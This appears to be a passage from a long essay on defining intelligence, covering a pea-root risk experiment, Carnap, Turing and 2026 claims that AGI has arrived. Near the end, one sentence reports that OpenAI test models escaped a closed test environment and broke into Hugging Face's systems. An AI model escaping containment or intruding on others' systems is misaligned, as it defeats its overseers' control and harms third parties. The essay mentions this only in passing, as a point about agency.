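People give a machine's absurd errors so much weight because the same errors in a person would suggest a serious problem. An adult who sincerely called a strawberry a poodle would probably be ill, and we would not trust them with unrelated tasks, such as preparing a tax return. People seem to reason about machines the same way. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that people lost trust in automated aids that failed at tasks people find easy. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people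 infer from one of a language model's answers what else it can do. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people's expectations did not match the models' pattern of abilities.

Claude, which had a part in the Riemann proof, also made an odd error in forecasting it. Mowshowitz reports that when somebody asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The forecast was poor, but it hardly detracts from the proof. Human forecasters, who expected a proof in about 2035, did not do well either.

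Errors still matter for other reasons. A hospital cannot use a classifier that misses one obvious tumour in fifty, however intelligent it is. A pattern of errors is also much stronger evidence than a single error. If a program answers a puzzle correctly but fails whenever the names in it change, it has probably memorised the puzzle, which counts against crediting it with reasoning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to AI's successes. They do not think that scoring above the human average on IQ tests, as language models can, establishes a humanlike range of abilities. They say such tests, at best, indicate broader ability only in humans.

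### Whether one scale would do after all

A critic can reply that abilities are less independent than this account suggests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that a single scale loses more information when abilities correlate more weakly. For humans, they rely on Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several fairly separate intelligences, but most researchers who study intelligence tests disagree with him. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets for a 1993 book and found a general factor, meaning that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. This factor typically accounts for somewhat under half of the differences in scores, so a single number is informative about people but leaves out a lot.

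Language models show a similar pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) examined 591 of them on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. In the same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported that a single dimension captured about 80% of the variation among models on standard benchmarks. A high score on one test is therefore some evidence of ability on similar tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel go slightly too far in ruling out such inferences.

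But the correlation could arise without a single underlying ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, developers who give a model more computing power and data may improve many separate skills at once. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI asked in 2025 whether benchmark scores move together because skills generalise or because developers work on all the benchmarks at the same time. He also found a second dimension in the scores, on which Anthropic's models stood out as good at acting as agents but weaker at mathematics, though that weakness evidently did not last.

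These studies mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier, and they compare language models only with one another. Deep Blue and AlphaFold would not fit the pattern, since each excels at one task and can't do the others. People would not fit it either, since someone who can tidy a kitchen may not be able to prove a theorem. A hospital choosing between two language models could reasonably start with their average scores, but those scores would be a poor guide for choosing between a model and a nurse, because the benchmarks don't include physical tasks such as lifting a patient out of bed.

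## Whether the definition or the intuition should give way

A hospital can compare a language model with a nurse task by task without deciding which is more intelligent. People who do want to decide need a way to handle conflicts between a formal definition and everyday judgement. They can change the judgement to fit the definition, or keep it and treat observers' reactions as part of what intelligence is. They can also replace the single concept with several, or stop using the word and name the ability they mean. A plant that finds food over several weeks is a good case for comparing these options, because some biologists call it intelligent under their definition, but few people who watched it would.

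### Peas with their roots in two pots

In 2016 The Scientist reported an experiment by Alex Kacelnik, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues. They divided the roots of each pea plant between two pots with the same average nutrient level, but kept the level constant in one pot and varied it in the other. After three months they weighed the roots. Plants given a low average nutrient level had grown more roots in the variable pot, while those given a high average had grown more in the constant one.

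A theory of risk makes the same prediction for hungry animals. Suppose a bird needs four seeds to survive the night. One patch always yields three, while another yields either one or five, with the same average. Only the variable patch gives the bird a chance of surviving. If the first patch always yields six and the second yields two or ten, the first is safer.

*The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* describes an experiment, lasting up to nine weeks, in which peas grew more roots in richer soil but also favoured roots whose soil was getting richer.

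Kacelnik's team noted that some of their results with peas might follow from the way roots respond to nitrogen, without any mechanism that evolved to deal with variability. Those results may therefore not show that the peas weigh risks and look ahead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a root grows by 0, 1, 4, 7 or 8 grams a month at nutrient levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Average level | Growth in the constant pot | Growth in the variable pot |
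|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 gram (always level 1) | 2 grams (half the time at level 0, half at level 2) |
| 3 | 7 grams (always level 3) | 6 grams (half the time at level 2, half at level 4) |

This plant would favour the variable pot when nutrients were scarce and the constant pot when they were plentiful, without detecting how much the levels vary. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring growth with nutrients held steady at each level and checking whether they can predict where the roots go from those measurements alone.

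### Changing the judgement

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that scientists often do best to replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He called this explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, describes four things he wanted from the new concept:

- **Similarity:** it should preserve many of the old concept's uses, or at least those that matter for the purpose in hand.
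- **Exactness:** it should belong to a clear and precise framework, where possible.
- **Fruitfulness:** it should help people to state laws, or connect the subject with established theories.
- **Simplicity:** it should be no more complicated than the other three aims require.

Carnap gave the example of whales, which people once counted as fish. Biologists stopped doing so because a different classification was more useful. Someone who knows that an animal is a mammal can predict that it breathes air and suckles its young, but can infer much less about its body from the fact that it swims in the sea. Carnap allowed a new concept to depart from the old one even in clear cases if the new one was useful enough.

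Anthony Trewavas, a plant biologist at the University of Edinburgh, would similarly change the everyday judgement of plants. In *Plant intelligence dux*, Trewavas (2024) describes plant intelligence as behaviour that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime. The peas qualify under this definition, whichever explanation of their root growth is correct. He thinks people miss the intelligence of plants because they see nature through "animal-tinted glasses" and are used to how fast animals move. *Epigenetic Memory as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior in Clonal Plants* also suggests that plants probably seem passive partly because they behave on a different timescale. Some of their responses are fast, however. Trewavas's laboratory found that a touch or blue light changed the calcium in plant cells in less than about a tenth of a second.

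The idea that people overlook slow things fits the experiments on timescale bias, but it only explains why they might be wrong about the peas. Trewavas also needs to show that his concept is fruitful. Hagai Shemesh, who worked on the pea experiment, says in the University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all!* that models made for human decisions and animal behaviour can predict what plants do. This is a gain, but it came from the concept of sensitivity to risk, and the prediction would have been the same if nobody had called the peas intelligent.

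Trewavas's definition is also very broad. He considers intelligence a fundamental property of all life, including bacteria, so calling an organism intelligent in his sense tells a biologist little except that it is alive. Classifying whales as mammals, by contrast, was useful partly because it separated them from most other animals in the sea.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once people state them more exactly. This is a good reply when the original question was confused. But someone who asks whether a pea plant is intelligent may want to know whether it works anything out. That question is reasonable, and a definition that counts any adaptive response as intelligence doesn't answer it.

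A new technical meaning can also mislead people who know only the old one. Nick (2021), in *Intelligence without neurons*, warns that giving new meanings to everyday words makes a debate ambiguous, and thinks this has contributed to the controversy over plants. He cites Turing in support, but Turing's worry was nearly the opposite. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, called it dangerous to define "machine" and "think" by their normal use, because whether machines can think would then be decided by something like a Gallup poll. He thought this absurd and replaced the question with his imitation game.

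### Keeping the judgement

Two years earlier, Turing had given observers a larger role. In a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard behaviour as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He added that we are hardly tempted to imagine intelligence in something if we can explain and predict what it does, or if we see little plan in it.

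The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), takes this to mean that intelligence is a response-dependent concept, like colour on some accounts. On such an account, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. According to Proudfoot, Turing held that a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average judge who can talk to it about anything in an imitation game. Each part of this criterion has a purpose:

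- The judge must be average, meaning not an expert on machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) suggests that Turing expected experts to explain away any intelligence they found.
- The game hides the machine, so that its looks do not count against it, and includes a human player, so that a judge's tendency to see human qualities affects both players.
- The machine must pass in the actual world, which excludes imaginary ones such as Block's giant table of conversations.
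- Passing is enough for intelligence but not necessary, so an intelligent machine could fail.

The philosopher Peter Millican disagrees with this reading and thinks Turing was describing a prejudice that people should guard against. Proudfoot replies that the imitation game depends on the judge's reaction, so it would be strange if Turing had thought all such reactions were mistakes.

An obvious objection is that the verdict depends on who is judging. Turing himself says, in a passage quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, that one man may consider an object intelligent while another does not. Proudfoot answers that only the average judge's reaction counts, and only under the conditions of the game, so one person's reaction cannot settle the matter. But somebody still has to choose the judge and the conditions, which *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language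 Understanding* (2023) describes as a typical problem for theories of this kind. In Jones and Bergen's games, for instance, judges could reject a partner for knowing too much, so being mistaken for a human is not quite the same as appearing intelligent.

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, objects that if intelligence depended on everyday judgements of it, an expert who denied that a machine was intelligent would be wrong merely for disagreeing with a novice. He also worries that such an account may be circular. We can explain redness by the sensation it causes without circularity, because the sensation is not itself red. But judging that something is intelligent takes intelligence, so the account may explain intelligence in terms of itself.

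Wheeler agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent but gives observers a smaller role. He compares intelligence with water. People first identified water by its look, taste and feel, and chemists later found that it consists of H₂O. Chemists can now use composition to correct judgements based on appearance. In the same way, judges might pick out machines that seem intelligent, and researchers could then find out what kind of computation the real cases have in common. A machine that passed the test by some other method would turn out not to be intelligent, just as fool's gold is not gold because it has a different composition.

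This solves the problem of the expert and the novice, but only if intelligent things share an underlying kind of computation. In the Aeon essay *What is intelligent life?*, Desmond and Haslam argue that they do not. They think "intelligence" is a label for a jumble of traits that helped human ancestors survive, and that people apply it when somebody or something solves a problem in an unexpected way. As observers learn how an animal does something, they become less surprised and give the animal less credit.

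Proudfoot's criterion does not apply to the peas, because it concerns computers and a plant cannot play the game. On a broader response-dependent account, whether the peas are intelligent would depend on how they appear to normal observers in normal conditions, but it is hard to say what conditions are normal for watching a root. It does not seem to move in real time, but it may seem to search in a film sped up several thousand times. On Desmond and Haslam's account, the peas could seem intelligent to somebody who has just heard about the experiment and stop seeming so once the growth curve explains the result, even though the plants have not changed. Keeping the intuition therefore makes it hard to learn about a thing from the judgement that it is intelligent, unless one also knows who made the judgement and when.

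### Using several concepts

In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, the psychologist Howard Gardner, with Furuzawa and Stachura (2024), suggests a checklist. The method comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who listed "symptoms of the aesthetic". An epic poem shows most of these symptoms and a sales bill shows few or none, so people can class only the poem as art. When the evidence is mixed, they can wait for more before deciding.

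Gardner and his colleagues propose six symptoms of intelligence. For each one, a judge decides whether the candidate shows it easily, possibly shows it or fails, or whether nobody can tell. They do not score the peas, but a judge might do so like this:

| Symptom | Verdict on the peas |
|---|---|
| Solves problems that its species may face | Easily: the roots grow where they do most good |
| Creates something that benefits itself or its group | Possibly, if new roots count |
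| Communicates useful information | Possibly: the experiment did not test this, but some other plants influence their neighbours chemically |
| Improves through practice or feedback | Cannot tell: three months of growth need not involve learning |
| Teaches other members of its species | Fails, as far as anyone knows |
| Shows awareness or consciousness | Cannot tell |

Gardner and colleagues find plants harder to judge than animals, partly because plants have no brain and nobody can tell whether they intend anything. They still think it reasonable to call plants intelligent when considering a whole species rather than a single plant. They cite goldenrod, which gives off chemicals when beetles attack it. Nearby goldenrod plants respond by growing faster and preparing their defences.

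The table is more informative than a yes or no because it shows what further evidence would help. But it still relies on judgement. The list has no weights, and Gardner and colleagues ask only for "a reasonable sample" of symptoms. A judge who requires two clear successes would reject the peas, while one who requires only one success and two possible ones would accept them. Including teaching on the list and leaving out speed was also a judgement.

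Another approach is to define the separate concepts more strictly. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, concludes that the evidence does not show plants to be intelligent in the strong sense, which involves conscious or deliberate problem-solving. She does accept a minimal kind of cognition without consciousness. It requires an organism to combine several signals according to context, choose flexibly among responses, use information beyond the immediate stimulus and adjust as a whole in ways that a simple link between stimulus and response cannot explain. The growth curve matters here because, if each root merely grows according to the nutrients around it, the experiment is poor evidence of cognition even in this minimal sense. The evidence would be stronger if the plant compared its two pots or kept track of past nutrient levels.

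Carnap accepted that one everyday concept may need several exact replacements. When scientists say that evidence confirms a theory, they may mean that it makes the theory very probable or only that it makes it more probable than before. Evidence that raises the probability from 1% to 10% confirms the theory only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap avoided this result by pointing out that some of the assumptions were true only in one sense and some only in the other. "Peas are intelligent" and "peas are not intelligent" could likewise both be true if the speakers mean different things by "intelligent".

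The drawback is that people have to say which concept they mean every time, and often they will not. For example, a magazine writer who calls plants intelligent in a headline is unlikely to add "in the minimal sense".

### Replacing the word

In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Luke Muehlhauser recommends avoiding the word when people disagree about its meaning. He takes the idea from a party game in which players must describe something without using the obvious words. His example is whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person uses “sound” to mean vibrations in the air, and the other uses it to mean an experience in somebody's mind. If they each say which they mean, they find that they agree about what happened in the forest.

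Muehlhauser himself uses "intelligence" to mean "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to achieve goals in many areas without using too many resources. He starts from Legg and Hutter's definition but objects that a gift of ten billion dollars would help him achieve his goals almost anywhere without making him more intelligent. He therefore divides an agent's success by the resources it uses. Legg and Hutter left resources out on purpose, so replacing the word does not end the disagreement about what to measure, though it does make the disagreement easier to see.

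The plant biologist Simon Gilroy follows similar advice. According to Gardner and colleagues, he speaks of "biological agency" rather than plant intelligence, meaning that plants actively pursue their own survival. A report on the peas wouldn't need either term. It could say that the plants grew more roots in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce, and add whether the growth curve predicts this.

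Gardner and colleagues worry that separate vocabularies would make it harder to compare plants, animals and people. Kacelnik's team could compare peas with birds because one theory of risk covered both. Replacing "intelligence" with "agency" or "problem-solving" may not help either, because those terms are hardly less disputed. Gardner and colleagues quote the writer Zoë Schlanger's complaint that even "communication" has no settled definition. Muehlhauser goes back to saying "intelligence" because it is shorter, and asks his readers to remember what he means by it.

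### Words and facts in the dispute over plants

Muehlhauser's method is useful for finding out what the biologists disagree about. Trewavas and the philosopher Paco Calvo are among the best-known defenders of plant intelligence, and the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz is one of their main critics. In 2024 Taiz and the historian Sharon Kingsland accused the defenders of relying on distorted and even fake quotations from eminent scientists of the past. Trewavas rejected the charge and complained that Kingsland and Taiz never said what they meant by intelligence. *Understanding otherness*, a journal editorial on the exchange, reports that Calvo and his colleagues accused the critics of confirmation bias but agreed that more empirical evidence was necessary.

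| Disputed claim | How one could settle it |
|---|---|
| Plants are intelligent | Mainly by agreeing on a definition |
| Plants have memories | By measuring which changes last, then agreeing on a definition |
| Plants can learn to connect two signals | By experiment |
| Plants are conscious | Unclear, because nobody has an accepted test |
| Defenders distorted historical quotations | By comparing the quotations with the originals |

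The dispute about plant memory is partly about what the word "memory" means. A plant that has survived a drought or an attack may respond more strongly the next time, which biologists call priming. Trewavas regards this as memory and cites a review that lists 15 published examples. Critics can accept those measurements and still decline to call the response memory. Immunologists speak of memory when the body responds faster to a virus that has infected it before, without implying that the immune system recalls the earlier infection.

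Whether plants can learn by association is a question of fact that no definition of intelligence can settle. Pavlov's dogs learned that one signal predicted food, and Trewavas says that plants can also connect two signals. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea seedlings had learned to treat the breeze from a fan as a sign of where light would appear. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants and found no evidence of this. If peas do learn in this way, they satisfy Gardner's fourth symptom, and calling them intelligent becomes more reasonable under most definitions.

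In *Debunking a myth*, Jon Mallatt, Taiz and colleagues examine 12 claims made for plant consciousness and separate consciousness from intelligence. They complain that defenders often use the same arguments for both. The complaint is fair, because accepting that plants adapt to their surroundings, and calling that intelligence, gives us no reason to think that they feel anything.

Other objections are about usefulness. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* reports that some critics think calling plants intelligent is unnecessary. They could agree with Trewavas about every experiment and still think this. Trewavas would then have to show, as Carnap would ask, what biologists can explain or predict only by using the word.

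### When an intuition counts against a definition

An intuition is poor evidence if it depends on something that both sides consider irrelevant. Researchers could show one group of people the peas' roots in real time and another group a film sped up to a human pace, and tell both groups what the plants had achieved. If only the first group denied that the plants were intelligent, their judgement would depend on how fast the roots appeared to move, and Trewavas could reasonably ignore it.

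Suppose instead that both groups said no because the plants were only carrying out a solution their ancestors had found. Minsky denies that beavers are intelligent for this reason, and the reason is consistent with Chollet's formula, in which a system gets no credit for a solution it starts with. The intuition would then be a serious objection to Trewavas's definition, which does not distinguish an inherited solution from one the individual found.

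An intuition also deserves more weight when it reveals a condition that the definition needs to serve its own purpose. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) want a definition that ignores how natural creatures think and looks only at what a system does. Yet they require the system to plan "in a timely manner". This fits the everyday association of intelligence with speed, but the definition also needs the condition to distinguish planning from blind search. Muehlhauser's example of ten billion dollars is similar, because a measure that rises when somebody becomes rich is not a good measure of ability.

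The same considerations apply to machines. Legg and Hutter's formula may rank a thermostat above Deep Blue, and most people would find this absurd. They would probably still think so if Deep Blue played more slowly or had never beaten Kasparov, because it would still choose good moves in positions its builders had never seen, while a thermostat only compares two temperatures. Their judgement is therefore a reason to doubt the formula's weights. The impression that generalist B is stupid because it takes eleven days over each move is much weaker evidence, since it might well disappear if people saw the same moves replayed at an ordinary pace.

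## How the gap shapes claims that AGI has arrived

Investors and governments may base decisions on whether somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually described as AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. That question therefore matters much more than whether a formula ranks a thermostat above Deep Blue. In September 2026 two leading figures in the industry said that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a precise definition.

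### Two announcements

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as telling reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

Huang had a financial interest in saying that AGI had arrived. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That interest is a reason to ask what Huang meant by his claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang had defined AGI in March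 as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Huang did not mention that test in September, and an analyst Roytburg interviewed called Astra's ability to pass it "a hypothetical".

Brockman was more cautious. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he calls AGI "this blurry thing" and says people have their own definitions of it. He was in effect treating AGI as a response-dependent concept, but he did not specify a judge or the conditions for judging. Proudfoot finds both in Turing's criterion.

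Without such conditions, users may judge a system by whatever they happen to notice. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra followed spoken instructions and turned a yellow circle into a 3D game within minutes. Viewers saw a quick and responsive system, but neither quality shows how broad its abilities are. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a field of study, found Astra useful but thought it only did faster what he could do himself.

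### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game, and states that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business tasks.

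Nobody had results for Astra on some of the older tests. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence about earlier GPT models. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee, which Astra could not attempt without a robot body.

The society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, released within days of the two announcements, came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra. Astra helped formalise and check it. Someone who remembers only that OpenAI's AI solved the problem could easily credit Astra.

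### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar games without instructions and scores higher for using fewer moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The foundation obtained the lower score in its standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models. There, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The higher score came from a set-up that also preserved Astra's reasoning between requests, in a form the foundation could not read, and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. The table shows the scores at each reasoning setting.

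| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap at the maximum setting is almost as large. Astra did better at the lowest setting with preserved reasoning than at the highest setting in the standard set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect from making the same two changes to the test of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

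Which score is really Astra's depends on what one counts as the system. A player who forgot everything between moves except what she had written on a notepad would play worse than with her memory intact, although she might reason just as well about each move. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard set-up, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But the human players kept their memories from move to move, so preserving Astra's reasoning arguably makes its position more like theirs.

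ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public it had tested earlier. The human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who completed it. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and acknowledges that it did not.

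ARC Prize nevertheless says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted by the Australian Computer Society, says that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI. He adds that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

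### One system, four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). The scores above don't measure this, because they show how many test tasks Astra completes, not how it compares with people who do such work for a living. It is also unclear how to measure "most". Suppose people who work at computers make up 45% of a country's workers and earn 60% of its wages. A system that outperformed all of them, and nobody else, would meet the definition by share of wages but not by share of workers. If physical work counts in full, Astra is far from meeting the definition, since it cannot nurse patients or lay bricks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the definition rests on a value judgement, because it treats work that is not economically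 valuable as less important.

Google DeepMind's scheme has levels instead of a single threshold. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separate how well a system performs from how general it is. One of those colleagues is Shane Legg, whose earlier formula with Hutter made no reference to people. This time the standard is human performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks:

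- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the top 1%.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that by this scheme the general systems of about 2024 had reached only the Emerging level. Astra must have reached it too, so it counts as "Emerging AGI". If that level is enough to count as AGI, then AGI arrived before Astra, and there was nothing new to announce in September. The Competent level is closer to what most people have meant by AGI. To place Astra there, evaluators would have to compare it with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), reports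 that existing tests lack the breadth and the robust human comparisons this requires.

The scheme also divides systems only into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. A system that has mastered 60% of human cognitive tasks would then rank below one that has mastered 95%, even if both are called general.

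The third definition comes from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides human cognition into ten components, such as reasoning, memory and perception, gives each 10% of the total score and adapts tests designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The published scores do not include Astra.

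GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. The same weakness could decide whether Astra counts as AGI. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model remembers by changing its parameters or by writing notes on a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues think workarounds like the scratchpad can hide a missing ability. This disagreement could change a system's score by up to ten percentage points. A system with full marks for everything except storing long-term memories would score 90%, even though it would forget each day's work.

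Roytburg connects this definition with a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage, who regard success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Few well-educated adults could do that, so the list sets a higher standard than the definition.

ARC Prize follows Chollet's idea that intelligence lies in learning efficiently, and defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra has met the efficiency requirement in one family of games if efficiency is measured in moves. It could also be measured in energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a player's brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, whereas testing Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 for each row and set-up in the table above. Nobody has measured how efficiently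 Astra learns most human skills, such as running a shop.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown; no, if physical work counts in full | A comparison with workers across the economy |
| DeepMind's levels | Emerging AGI: yes. Competent AGI: unknown | A comparison with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unknown | A score for Astra |
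| ARC Prize, after Chollet | Efficient in one family of games; otherwise unknown | Evidence about most other skills |

Newer models clearly qualify only for a label that already applied to older ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly finds that only a definition based on performance supports the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. However, the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and the paper's author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, did all the scoring alone.

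Better data would fill the gaps in the table, but people who agreed on everything a system had done might still disagree about whether it was AGI. For example, a system that did nearly all paid work superbly, after training on enormous amounts of data for each job, would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not Chollet's criterion.

### The argument from behaviour

Another approach is to start from clear cases instead of a strict definition. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist took it in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer that it does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

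1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is good at everything.
2. We conclude that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive.
3. Current language models converse, solve problems and answer questions across many fields, often as well as experts.
4. General intelligence explains this better than rival accounts, such as mindless imitation, whose supporters have to retreat after each new success.
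5. By the standard we apply to people, the models therefore have general intelligence.

In a discussion on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin treats such reasoning as inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. A doctor reasons this way when diagnosing Lyme disease in a patient who has a fever and a spreading rash after a recent tick bite. Each symptom could have another cause, but Lyme disease would explain both.

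Maudlin objects that inferring intelligence from behaviour must take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but they should look harder if they learn that somebody has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, a good answer is evidence of intelligence when it comes from an unaided person, but may not be when it comes from a machine built to produce good answers. He also uses the example of a giant table of replies, like Block's machine.

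He is right that origins matter, since the answer to an exam question may have been in a model's training text. But this explains some successes better than others. ARC Prize's unpublished games are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data, and stored answers would not have supplied the rules.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes the stronger claim that predicting the next piece of text explains what language models do, without any need to appeal to intelligence. Engineers know that the models work this way, but nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour.

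A model's general mechanism explains why it produces likely text, but leaves much else unexplained, such as how it found a proof that nobody had written before. Vannacci's reasoning also shares a problem with Minsky's use of "intelligence" for whatever nobody yet understands, because a complete explanation of the brain would remove the need to call people intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people would still count as intelligent because the concept came from them, but then the known mechanism would no longer be the reason for excluding the machine.

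Other critics doubt that the conclusion follows even if the models are intelligent in some sense. Daniel Story, in the same discussion, points out that Chen and colleagues start from a common description of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They answer the objection that language models have no bodies by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says it could not do the human tasks that involve controlling a body, so it might not fit their starting description.

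Will Conner makes a similar complaint about agency. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not do this, and compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted. The comparison shows that something could know a great deal without having its own aims, but it doesn't answer Conner's question of whether such a thing would be generally intelligent. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This shows that models can take unexpected steps, but not necessarily that they set their own goals.

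Chen and colleagues contradict Chollet on learning. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The two may play equally good chess, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent, and he would expect that player to do better at the next unfamiliar game. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, agrees with Chollet. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

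*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, rejects the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence, rather than the article's answer to it. The post describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. Chen and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since they say that any exact threshold is arbitrary and that people, too, have different strengths. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no behaviour could ever show intelligence in a machine, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular system can do a particular job.

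### Whether the dispute grows because the target is near

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI once expected a single moment when everyone would recognise that AGI had arrived. He now thinks that Astra, the model before it or the one after it will cross most people's threshold for AGI. On this view, people argue more about the definition because AGI is near. Similarly, if two drivers are heading for London and one means the ring road while the other means Trafalgar Square, they agree that they have not arrived when they are 600 kilometres away, but start to disagree when they are 20 kilometres from the square.

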